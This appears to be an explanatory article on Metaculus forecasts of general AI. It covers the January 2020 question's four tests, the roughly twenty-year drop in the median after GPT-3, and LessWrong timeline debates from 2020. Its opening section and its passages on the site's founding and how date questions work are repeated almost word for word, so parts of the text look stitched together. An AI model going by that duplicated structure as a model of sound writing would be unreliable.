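# Metaculus forecasts of general AI in 2020 and the effect of GPT-3

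## What did Metaculus ask about general AI in January 2020?

Metaculus is a website where users forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy, without betting money. In 2020 it opened two questions about when developers would announce the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person. The first opened in January, and the second, with harder tests, opened in August. Between the two, the AI company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, and the median date on the January question moved about twenty years earlier. The median date is the date by which the forecast gave a 50% chance that the announcement had happened. How much that change means depends on the four fairly specific tests in the January question.

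By Metaculus' own account, the site began with the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Aguirre had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI and other technologies. Metaculus resembles a prediction market, but its users enter their probabilities directly and the site combines them. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the forecast.

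### How a date question works

Metaculus started with yes-or-no questions and, at the end of 2016, added questions whose answers are numbers or dates. Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016) explains that in the new format, each user spreads a fixed amount of probability over a range of possible answers. The score depends on how much probability the user put on the correct answer, so a narrow forecast scores well if it is right and badly if it is wrong.

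The user drags sliders under a bell-shaped curve. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, a study of Metaculus forecasts, describes the curve as a logistic distribution with a centre μ and a width s.

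## What did Metaculus ask about general AI in January 2020?

Metaculus is a website where users forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy, without betting money. In January 2020 it opened a question about when developers would announce the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person. It opened a second question, with harder tests, in August. Between the two, the AI company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, and the median date on the January question (the date by which forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of having been announced) moved about twenty years earlier. The January question defined AGI by four fairly specific tests, and how much the shift means depends on those tests.

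According to Metaculus, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started the site. Aguirre had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI and other technologies. Metaculus users enter their probabilities directly, and the site combines them into a forecast. A prediction market is similar, but its traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the forecast.

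### How a date question works

Metaculus started with yes-or-no questions and added questions about numbers and dates at the end of 2016. Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016) explained that in the new format, each user spreads a fixed amount of probability over a range of possible answers. The score depends on how much probability the user put on the correct answer, so a narrow forecast scores well if it is right and badly if it is wrong.

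The user drags sliders under a bell-shaped curve. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), a study of forecasts on the site, describes the curve as a logistic distribution with centre μ and width s. Under one such curve, the probability that the event has happened by date t is 1/(1 + e^(−(t−μ)/s)). Half the probability lies before μ, and the middle half lies within about 1.1 × s of μ. A user can mix up to five curves, which helps if they think general AI will come either soon or not for a century.

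Metaculus then combines everyone's curves into the Community Prediction. It keeps only each user's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. On a date question, the weighted curves add up to a single distribution, and people quote its median as the forecast date.

In an invented example of the effect, five people have each forecast with a single curve of width s = 10 years, and the newer forecasts are for earlier dates.

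| Order (n) | Forecaster's own median | Weight e^√n | Share of total weight | Forecaster's probability by the start of 2045 | Share × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 2070 | 2.72 | 9.3% | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2060 | 4.11 | 14.1% | 18.2% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2050 | 5.65 | 19.3% | 37.8% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 2040 | 7.39 | 25.3% | 62.2% | 15.7% |
| 5 (newest) | 2035 | 9.36 | 32.0% | 73.1% | 23.4% |

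The last column adds up to 49.7%, so the community median falls just after the start of 2045. With equal weights it would fall in late 2050. If the first forecaster changed their forecast from 2070 to 2035, it would become the newest forecast and get the largest weight. The others would each drop a place, and the community median would move more than five years earlier, to late 2039.

The same thing happens on real questions, although they have more forecasters and their medians move less easily. With 400 forecasters, the 20 most recent forecasts get about 41% of the weight. A small group who revise after news can therefore shift the median a long way, even if most earlier forecasters don't change their forecasts.

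In *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a Metaculus employee points out that a forecast's weight depends on its place in the order of forecasts, not its age, so it loses influence only when other people forecast after it. Metaculus now withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after a tenth of a question's lifetime, but that is 18 years for a question due to stay open until 2200.

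### The January question

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is question 3479 on Metaculus. Anthony Aguirre posted it on 18 January 2020, with a closing date of 1 January 2200. Its full text survives in *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (Our World in Data, 2020), a copy that a news mirror filed under Our World in Data's name in March 2023.

Aguirre said he asked because experts disagreed so widely. The background text cites two surveys. In the first, half of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth didn't expect the chance to reach 50% until 2100 or later. In the second, the middle half of the combined probability distribution ran from 2040 to well past 2100. Aguirre wanted the Metaculus community to narrow these ranges.

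Under Metaculus' rules, only the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when a question is settled and with what answer, count. The background section informs forecasters. The question concerned a single software system able to pass four tests, so someone who read about the surveys and entered a date for "high level machine intelligence" would have been answering a different question.

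### The four tests

The first is a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize." In a Turing test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest that gave a bronze medal each year to the most humanlike entrant and reserved a one-off silver medal for a program that judges could not distinguish from a person in text conversation. Nobody had won the silver by January 2020. The recent bronze winner, Mitsuku, relied largely on hand-written rules, and a patient judge could tell it was a machine without much trouble.

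The second test is a score of 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves through ordinary knowledge of the world. In "The jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall," the word "it" means the jug. If "tall" is changed to "low," it means the cupboard. Grammar doesn't help, since the two sentences have the same structure. The set named in the question is WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 such problems, filtered to remove many that a program could answer from word associations alone. People scored 94% on it, and the best model at the end of 2019 scored about 79%. A model had already reached 90% on the original, much smaller Winograd set, which is probably why Aguirre specified a robust version.

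For the third test, the system has to reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In 2016 that meant scoring 600 out of 800. The system receives only images of the exam pages, so it must read the text, equations and diagrams itself. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, though other mathematics problems are allowed if they are "arguably distinct" from them. This limit is meant to stop a system from passing by memorization. In January 2020 the closest system was GeoS, a 2015 program from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which read both text and diagrams. It handled only geometry and got 49% of official SAT geometry questions right, which its developers equated to a score of about 500.

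According to the question's text, a typical college-educated person could easily complete all four tests. That overstates how easy this one is, since by definition three quarters of the students who take the exam score below the required mark.

The fourth test is to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game in which the player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of traps, collecting keys to open doors. Points are rare and one wrong step is fatal, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no feedback. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program scored zero on it. The Metaculus question requires a system to learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and to explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

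An OpenAI program had occasionally found all 24 rooms in 2018, so by 2020 exploration was no longer the obstacle. But the program had needed billions of frames of practice, and the test's limit of 100 hours comes to 21.6 million frames at the Atari's 60 frames a second. The test therefore measured how fast a system could learn, and the best programs were roughly a hundred times too slow.

### One system, and who decides

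These results all came from different programs, but the question requires a single "unified" system. Our World in Data's copy of the question gives examples of what such a system can do: explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or report its progress and identify objects while playing a video game. Aguirre added that this requirement was meant to exclude a bundle of specialised parts, not to add a test of introspection.

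It is still unclear what counts as one system. A language model that uses a separately trained program to play a game can discuss the game perfectly well, but people can disagree about whether the two form a single system.

If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The author, Aguirre, chooses both experts "in good faith", which gives him considerable influence over the decision. A direct demonstration is enough to settle the question, and so is a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system could pass, without an outside test.

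The date that counts is the day the developers first publicly describe the system and its capabilities, in a talk, press release, paper or other report. Even if the system goes unnoticed for a year, the answer is still the date of that first announcement.

### Changes to the name and the text

The words "weakly general" were added to the question later. In August 2020 its criteria defined "an artificial general intelligence", where the 2023 copy has "AI system", and the old web address of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* preserves the original title. A blog post from April 2022 still called it the AGI question. Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) shows that the new title was in use by January 2023. Metaculus therefore probably renamed the question between those dates, although the blogger may have kept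 using a familiar name.

Renaming the question did not change its four tests, which were worded the same in August 2020 as in the copy from March 2023. Forecasters in 2020 were therefore giving dates for what the site would later call weak general AI, although the question's title at the time implied full general AI.

A later edit changed the substance of the question. By 2026 the text no longer included the limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Metaculus' policy is to be wary of changing open questions, because an edit that alters the meaning can hurt people who have already forecast. But there was a practical reason to remove this limit. Developers now train language models on enormous quantities of web text, where old SAT papers are easy to find, and hardly any developer could show that fewer than ten had slipped in. Without the limit, the test is easier to pass and much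 easier to check, but forecasts from before and after the edit are not about quite the same event.

### Which tests AI has since passed

AI systems have passed the Winograd test when it is considered separately. A Google model trained on WinoGrande examples scored 96% in 2022. In 2023, GPT-4 reached the mathematics threshold with a score of 700, as reported by OpenAI, but it did not meet the original limit on training data or work from a plain set of page images.

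Whether AI has passed the Turing test is more a matter of judgment. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. This is close to what the silver medal was for, but five minutes is short, and someone who reads "reliably" strictly might want longer conversations with more suspicious judges.

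The *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement is the awkward one to check, because AI companies do not usually report results on the game when they release a model. Results from specialised game-playing programs do not count, because the same system must learn the game within 100 hours, hold the conversation and sit the exam. A company could have a model that can do all of this and never test it.

The question was still open at the end of October 2025, when Anthony's page listed about 1,700 forecasters and an estimate of October 2027.

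## How far did the forecast move after GPT-3?

The median on the January question fell from somewhere between 2050 and 2055 in early 2020 to about 2032 in August. GPT-3 passed none of the four tests and could not attempt two of them. The question had so few forecasters at first that a handful of people could have caused most of the drop.

### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. OpenAI described it in a paper at the end of May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training. Its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, had a very similar design with 1.5 billion parameters.

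The paper's main finding was that GPT-3 could do a new task when given a few examples in the prompt (the text that the model continues), without any change to its parameters. Until then, developers had usually trained a language model further on thousands of examples of a single task. With GPT-3, someone who wanted translations could type three English words with their French equivalents, then a fourth English word, and the model would usually supply the French.

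OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3 in different sizes, and the larger ones gained more from examples in the prompt. On WinoGrande, the set of pronoun problems named in the Metaculus question, the smallest version did little better than guessing. The full model scored 70.2% with no examples and 77.7% with them, while the question required 90%. A model trained specifically on WinoGrande had already reached 84.6%, but people were impressed that GPT-3 came close to that without special training.

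GPT-3 handled only text, so it could not take the SAT test, which used images of exam pages, or play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Even if someone had typed the exam out, GPT-3 would have struggled with the mathematics. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right.

GPT-3 could at least attempt a Turing test. When OpenAI asked people whether short news articles were written by GPT-3 or a human, they were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. But a Turing test judge can ask follow-up questions, and early users soon found that GPT-3 would answer nonsense questions as if they made sense.

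Anyone who moved their date because of GPT-3 was therefore making a judgment about its successors.

### The paper and the API

On 11 June, two weeks after the paper, OpenAI (2020) announced an API, a service that lets other people's software send text to the model and receive its continuation. The paper contained only the results OpenAI had chosen to report, but with the API, outsiders could try their own tasks. In the announcement, OpenAI invited them to "program" the model by showing it a few examples.

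Few people could use the GPT-3 API at first, because it began as a private beta. In July, *MIT Technology Review* reported in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* that OpenAI had begun "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants only the week before, and that social media had filled with reactions. Most forecasters probably saw what the API could do through other people's screenshots, well after the announcement.

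There is no known median from June or July 2020, and no known comment from those months in which a forecaster attributes a change of date to the paper or the API, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. Metaculus' stored forecast history might help separate them, because any fall in the median before 11 June could not be due to the API.

### The median in 2020

The available figures all come from people who looked back two or three years later. Scott Alexander's 2023 blog post *Through a Glass Darkly* compares several kinds of AI forecast, including the two Metaculus questions. A 2023 news article in The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, gives a starting figure. Two more come from comments by Greg Colbourn and a user called AllAmericanBreakfast on Leong's 2022 forum post, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*.

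| Date the median refers to | Median date for general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the question, January 2020 | 2055 | Alexander |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
| After GPT-3, no month given | 2033 | Alexander |
| August 2020 | 2032 | Colbourn, under Leong's post |
| November 2020 | 2032 | AllAmericanBreakfast, under Leong's post |

The forecast fell by 17 to 23 years, depending on which figures one compares. The one-year difference between the figures after the fall is trivial, especially if people were reading from a graph. Alexander also describes a version of the forecast that gives more weight to users with good track records, and if he used that version, his figures should differ slightly from the ordinary community prediction. The starting figures differ by five years, which could be a real change, because a median based on so few people can easily move that far in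 a few weeks.

A bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of a median for the days just before the GPT-3 paper. The forecast could have begun to fall in March or April. Alexander attributes the fall to GPT-3, and the timing fits, but the other figures show only that the forecast fell between early 2020 and August.

Alexander also writes that in 2020, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote a long report on AI timelines for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the forecasts on the Metaculus AI questions were in the late 2030s and early 2040s, which is hard to reconcile with the table. He may have been averaging the January and August questions, or describing a time when the forecast dates were still getting earlier.

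The starting figure may not have been very informative either. Alexander discusses "Platt's Law", named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that people tend to put advanced AI about 30 years away whatever year it is. That is soon enough to interest people but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. He applies the idea to surveys of AI researchers, but the early 2020 median of 2050 was also exactly 30 years away. If the first forecasters chose that date because it sounded respectable, it would not have taken much evidence to change it.

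### How few forecasts it took

The question had about 20 forecasters at the start, according to The Decoder. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, and users' rule of thumb is that about √n new forecasts will substantially move the median on a question with n forecasters. By that rule, it would have taken four or five new forecasts at the start and about 17 in early April 2022, when the question had 298 forecasters.

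The weighting formula bears this out. With 20 forecasters, the five most recent forecasts have 54% of the total weight.

In an invented example, either new forecasters or changed forecasts can produce a fall of the size that Alexander reports. Twenty people have each entered a curve centred on 2055 with a width of s = 12 years, so the community median is 2055. If ten newcomers enter a curve centred on 2030 with s = 5 after GPT-3, and the original twenty change nothing, the newcomers get 71% of the weight and the median falls to the start of 2033. If nobody joins but eight of the original twenty switch to the 2030 curve, the median falls to late 2032.

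The graph would look almost the same in two very different cases. In the first, nobody has changed their mind about AI, but the question has attracted people who already expected it sooner. In the second, 40% of the forecasters have moved their dates by 25 years.

There were probably more than 20 forecasters by August 2020, although no source gives the number. If there were 100, about 21 of them would have had to switch to the early curve to produce the same fall, which is still a small group to represent the community's opinion.

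### The rise in 2021 and the second fall

The median later rose from 2032, reaching 2047 by October 2021, according to Colbourn. That reversed 15 years of the earlier drop of roughly 20. The median then began to fall again, and it dropped sharply in April 2022. Leong reported a median of 2036 on 12 April, down six years from 2042. The earlier figure agrees with The Decoder, which puts the median at October 2042 about a year before its 2023 article.

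According to Alexander, most Metaculus commenters attributed the drop to PaLM, a language model that Google had described in a paper that month. PaLM was similar to GPT-3 in design but much larger, and its performance continued to improve with size about as earlier research had predicted. Alexander also mentions Gato, a DeepMind model that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. Gato fits the January question better than PaLM does, but DeepMind published it in May, too late to explain the median that Leong reported.

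Some figures are available on who was forecasting during this second fall. In a comment on Leong's post, the economist Basil Halperin asked whether existing forecasters had moved their dates or new ones had arrived with earlier dates, and noted that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. AllAmericanBreakfast counted about 60 new forecasters in a few days and suspected that excitement on forums and blogs had brought them in.

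Metaculus' weighting can give newcomers most of the influence on a question even if they increase the number of forecasters by only a quarter. If the 70 newcomers had also been the last 70 people to forecast, they would have held about 87% of the weight. Their actual share was lower because some existing forecasters also revised their dates. One existing forecaster who did so was Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, who returned to his forecast that April and May after leaving it unchanged for about two years.

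Halperin argued that both kinds of change are informative, and they would be equally informative on a market where people bet real money. But on Metaculus a newcomer can move the forecast without finding anyone to bet against, and the people most likely to seek out a question about general AI the week a big AI paper comes out are the ones it impressed.

The same thing could well have happened in 2020, when the question had far fewer forecasters and GPT-3 was attracting a lot of attention. But this is a guess, because there are no counts of new and returning forecasters for that summer.

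### Did forecasters over-update?

Alexander thinks Metaculus users "over-updated on GPT-3." They cut 20 years from the forecast date, restored 15 "for approximately no reason," and then cut even more in response to papers that confirmed what most users already believed.

The argument is partly convincing, because a forecaster who expects to push a date back later should push it back now, so a good forecast should not move predictably. When a forecast moves 20 years earlier and then most of the way back without comparable news, at least one of the two moves was probably a mistake.

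Colbourn suggested that the forecast may have recovered because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. GPT-3 had come out little more than a year after GPT-2, and by October 2021 there had been no successor for 17 months, so it was reasonable to think that progress had slowed somewhat. But it is hard to explain a 15-year shift this way. For someone with a bell-shaped curve centred on 2032, fourteen months without general AI would by themselves push the median back by well under a year. OpenAI was also still releasing new kinds of models in 2021, including one that wrote computer code and another that drew pictures from descriptions.

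Forecasters may have moved too little in 2020. The 2023 estimate was January 2026, according to The Decoder. If that was right, the 2032 median after GPT-3 was about six years too late and the 2047 median of October 2021 was 21 years too late, so the larger error was moving the forecast back. Alexander himself observes that, if the 2023 estimate was right, the estimate three years earlier had been 25 years off.

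Alexander could answer that a forecast should be judged on the evidence people had when they made it. If GPT-3 justified moving the date by only five or ten years, a move of 20 was excessive even if the new date was closer to the truth. This is a fair point, but it depends on how far GPT-3 should have moved the forecast, which he does not estimate.

The forecasters he quotes were mostly defending or attacking the 2022 fall, but their comments also bear on 2020. The user Tenobrus said that GPT-3 and related papers had suggested a plausible law for how models improve with size, and that the 2022 results confirmed it. On this view, it made sense for the forecast to move partway in 2020 and further in 2022, but the view does not explain why the forecast rose in between. TemetNosce, one of the site's top 100 forecasters, thought the community had been "wildly out of line with progress" before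 the 2022 drop and expected the question to resolve in the middle or later part of the decade.

Kokotajlo explained sudden moves differently. In his view, people often change their forecasts because a big release prompts them to think the question through again. If he is right, part of a large shift after GPT-3 would come from overdue rethinking rather than from a reaction to the model itself.

The group of users may also have changed over time. If people who joined in the summer of 2020 predicted early dates and those who joined later were more sceptical, the median could have fallen and then risen without any individual revising their forecast too far.

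### Has later progress vindicated the fall?

The median continued to fall after April 2022. On 24 March 2023, it was a little over two years away, according to *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023). The later figures in this table come from Metaculus' own pages.

| Date the median refers to | Median date | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2047 | not given | Colbourn, under Leong's 2022 post |
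| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 354 | Leong and Halperin |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | not given | Leong |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 747 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1,554 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1,674 | Metaculus |
| November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | about 1,700 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | about 1,700 | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 1,800 | Metaculus |

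If the question resolves near the latest median, every median from 2020 will have been too late. The median of 2032 would be about five years too late, and the starting medians more than twenty. The fall would then have been in the right direction and not too large.

More recent forecasts of AI have also tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. His review does not cover forecasts from 2020, but it makes it hard to argue that people who moved their dates earlier after GPT-3 had fallen for hype.

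It also counts in their favour that GPT-3's direct successors later did well on tests in the question. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) relayed a post in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that AI had met three of the four requirements, all except the Atari game. Mollick credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, but it fell 12 points short of 90% on WinoGrande and just missed 90% even on the older, easier Winograd set. He also counted three different models, although the question requires a single system.

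The median also moved about 18 months later between December 2024 and June 2026, then moved partway back. It was almost exactly two years away in December 2024, November 2025 and June 2026. This is odd because Todd found that AI exceeded nearly everyone's expectations during that period. The most likely explanation is that forecasters became less sure when anyone would run the *Montezuma's Revenge* test on a general-purpose model.

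Even a resolution in 2027 would be imperfect evidence about the forecasts made in the summer of 2020, because the question still limited SAT training data then. Ryan Carey also pointed out in a comment on Leong's 2022 post that a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to automate all human work.

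## What reasons did forecasters on LessWrong give in the summer of 2020?

The Metaculus median does not show why anyone changed their forecast. The fullest record of people's reasoning comes from LessWrong, a forum whose users discuss rationality and the risks of AI. In August 2020, people posted their forecasts for human-level AI in a thread there, and others questioned them. Much of the argument was about the scaling hypothesis, the view that making existing kinds of neural network much larger is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence.

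### Irpan's revision

A blog post by the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan, *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), prompted the thread. In the post, dated 18 August 2020, he revised his 2015 forecast for AGI, which he defined as a system that matches or beats people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. He had originally given AGI a 10% chance by 2045, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. He now gave it 10% by 2035 and 50% by 2045, and kept 90% by 2070. His median had moved by five years, compared with about twenty for the Metaculus median.

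Irpan had changed his mind before people began experimenting with GPT-3, which only prompted him to write the post. One of his reasons was that he had judged the problem by the research tools of 2015 and forgotten that tools improve. Another was that most successful systems in 2015 learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, so he had expected labelling to hold the field back. GPT-3 learned from web text that nobody had labelled. He also raised the share of progress he credited to computing power from 50% to 65%. He argued that new ideas depend on a fairly small number of researchers, while consumers all over the world pay for better hardware.

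He did not think GPT-3 by itself justified a radical change, because it had "no notion of intent or agency" and learning without labels might work well only for language. The second worry did not last long, because in early 2021 OpenAI released image models that had learned from pictures and captions from the web.

Irpan admitted that the size of his revision was a gut feeling. His revised forecast is oddly uneven, with a 10% chance that general AI arrives in the first 15 years and a 40% chance that it arrives in the next ten. LessWrong users noticed this, and when one of them plotted his numbers as a curve, others wanted to plot their own forecasts.

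### A median of 2047 and a peak in 2033

Each answer in the thread had to be a probability distribution, which users drew with Elicit, a tool from the research organisation Ought. They divided the years from 2021 to 2100 into intervals and gave each a probability. Any remaining probability went to "after 2100", which included never.

Fourteen people posted forecasts. One of the organisers combined them in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, weighting each by the votes its comment had received. The combined median was 20 June 2047, but the most likely date was 2 November 2033. Individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100.

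The combined forecast peaked in 2033, but its median was 2047 because most of the probability lay after the peak. About 30% fell before 2036 and about 20% after 2100, with the other half spread over the 64 years in between.

The early peak came from people who thought existing methods might be enough. They expected those methods either to succeed fairly soon or to reach a limit, so they concentrated their probability in the same few years, typically 2023 to 2033. Those who thought AGI needed a new approach typically gave dates from 2035 to 2060 and had little reason to favour any one year.

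The figure to compare with the Metaculus median of 2032 from the same month is 2047, not the peak of 2033. Part of that 15-year gap exists because the thread never fixed a definition, and several people forecast something harder than the January question's four tests. Votes are also a strange way to weight forecasts, since readers may have voted for a comment because it was interesting.

### Scaling in three stages

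Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher, used a Metaculus definition, which he summarised as a single model that can "see, talk, act, and reason." He split his forecast into two parts. In the first, developers reach AGI in three stages by scaling and combining existing techniques.

| Stage | Chance that it works | Time needed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level language model | 3/4 | 1.5 to 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
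| Adding vision | 2/3 | 2 to 6 more years | 4 years |
| Adding action, such as navigating web pages | 1/2 | 0 to 6 more years | 2 years |

All three stages have to work, so the chance is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 25%. The median times add up to 8.5 years, which gives early 2029, and the shortest and longest times give 2024 and 2037.

The other 75% covered routes that need several fundamental breakthroughs. Perez had no way to predict when these would happen, so he spread 60% evenly over the years to 2100, or about 0.76% a year, and left 15% for after 2100. Scaling contributes its whole 25% by 2037, and the breakthrough routes contribute another 25% after about 33 years, so the overall median falls in late 2053. The distribution still peaks near 2029 because the 25% for scaling is spread over only 13 years, which adds an average of 1.9% a year to the 0.76%.

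The curve Perez actually posted had a median of 2046, because Elicit had smoothed the flat part into a slope that favoured earlier years. His median was still well over a decade later than the Metaculus median, although he used Metaculus' definition.

Developers have since followed the route that Perez gave a one in four chance. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about when he expected a human-level language model. Whether or not it was one, it could also read images, for which Perez had allowed four more years. Models that operate a web browser followed in 2024 and 2025.

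### Counting from 1956

The user datscilly posted a forecast made after reading an article about GPT-3, but gave most weight to a rule that ignores GPT-3 altogether. The rule assumes that the present is a random moment in the whole search for AGI. There is then an even chance that the search is less than half over, in which case the remaining wait is longer than the wait so far. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research conventionally began, the wait so far was 64 years. The chance of AGI within t years is then

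P(t) = t/(t + 64).

The rule gives a 25% chance of AGI within 21 years (by about 2041), 50% within 64 years (about 2084) and 75% within 192 years (about 2212). Datscilly combined it with a second estimate, which assumed that current machine learning would scale to AGI and gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2045.

One objection was that the rule makes the next year the most likely one for AGI to arrive. It gives AGI a 7% chance of arriving within five years, and a commenter thought people knew enough about the state of AI in 2020 to give a lower number.

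Another commenter suggested counting the work that researchers had done instead of the years that had passed. This gives a much earlier date because most AI researchers had joined the field recently. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every ten years, so does the total work ever done, and the median moves from 2084 to 2030. But someone replied that it is unclear what "halfway" means here, since the same reasoning would put the field halfway to both an artificial rat brain and superintelligence.

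Datscilly's rule is weak evidence by itself, because the choice of what to count can move the median by half a century. It may still be better than Perez's even spread for dating breakthroughs. In the comments on *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, the organiser replaced the even spread with datscilly's curve and got a median of 2040. Perez preferred the result but worried that it counted scaling twice, because datscilly's rule covers every route to AGI.

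### What was GPT-3 evidence of?

People had been arguing about this since the GPT-3 paper came out. In late May the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), a heavy user of GPT-2, called the paper disappointing because GPT-3 was a bigger GPT-2 and everyone already knew that bigger models did better. The blogger also pointed to one of the paper's graphs, on which a single example in the prompt improved the results but further examples added little, and thought this did not look much like learning.

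The arithmetic results also puzzled nostalgebraist. OpenAI had put 50 solved problems in each prompt, but if GPT-3 had learned arithmetic from its training text, it should not have needed 50 examples to recognise an addition problem. It might instead have worked out the rules from the examples, but that would require a general reasoning ability that would be astonishing in a language model and that OpenAI had not demonstrated. The blogger suggested testing GPT-3 on invented kinds of arithmetic with different rules.

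The commenter dxu replied that on several tasks performance had barely improved with size among the smaller models, then risen sharply in the largest. Arithmetic was the clearest case, with little progress up to 6.7 billion parameters and rapid progress from there to 175 billion. If abilities can appear this suddenly, a lack of progress so far is weak evidence about how the next model will perform. Nostalgebraist thought most of the jumps on the other tasks were noise. Another commenter said the paper had raised their estimate of the chance that transformative AI was within five years from about 20% to 30%.

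Later, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism but admitted missing that OpenAI seriously meant people to use models through prompts. This was a big oversight, because people now normally use models by typing requests in ordinary language.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took the opposite view. The essay was listed in Gwern's *May 2020 News* (2020), and by *July 2020 News* (2020) Gwern had expanded it considerably. Its argument starts from a formula for a language model's average error in predicting text:

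L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048).

Here C is the computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second). GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives an error of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would reduce the error by 28%, to 1.24.

Gwern expected this last part of the error to matter most. A model first learns spelling and common phrases, which removes most of its mistakes. The remaining mistakes are rarer and harder to fix, such as forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago. A model can only avoid them by keeping track of what is going on. Gwern acknowledged that learning to do this might have required more text than exists, or impossibly large models, but thought GPT-3 had made those worries less plausible.

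The argument's weakness is that the formula predicts a model's error but not which abilities come with it. Gwern's answer to what a larger model would learn was "I don't know." In the essay, he did make one guess about a test in the January question, that models would master WinoGrande by about 10 trillion parameters. The Google model that later passed that test was far smaller, although it had been trained specifically for it.

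### Money and physical limits

In July 2020, *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, by the machine learning researcher Andy Jones, argued that companies could already build far more powerful systems but had not realised it. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so they could easily afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger. Jones expected such projects within months.

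Jones thought there was enough text to train on, but was less sure there were enough chips. GPT-3 had needed chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a few companies attempting a hundredfold increase could buy up the whole supply.

Jones was right that companies could afford such a model, but they wanted to build one later than he expected. Nobody built one in the following months. Nine months after publishing *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and said that convincing the people with the budgets was much harder than he had thought. Gwern had given a reason in the comments: Google and DeepMind had the money but did not believe in scaling as OpenAI did. In a 2025 note added to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern wrote that the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, had panicked the large companies into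 competing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median was late 2034, made a similar argument about computing power. If AGI needed less than 100,000 times as much as existing systems used, companies could build it with the money and chips they already had, probably within about five years. If it needed more than 10 million times as much, it would require new ideas. Ben Pace, another of the thread's organisers, thought the more likely obstacle was a huge engineering project, and pointed to how long the Large Hadron Collider had taken to build. Kokotajlo replied that this mattered mainly if the answer lay between his two figures, a narrow range. A year later he conceded that scaling was harder than he had assumed, because very large increases would require new chip factories, but he still moved his median to an earlier date, 2030.

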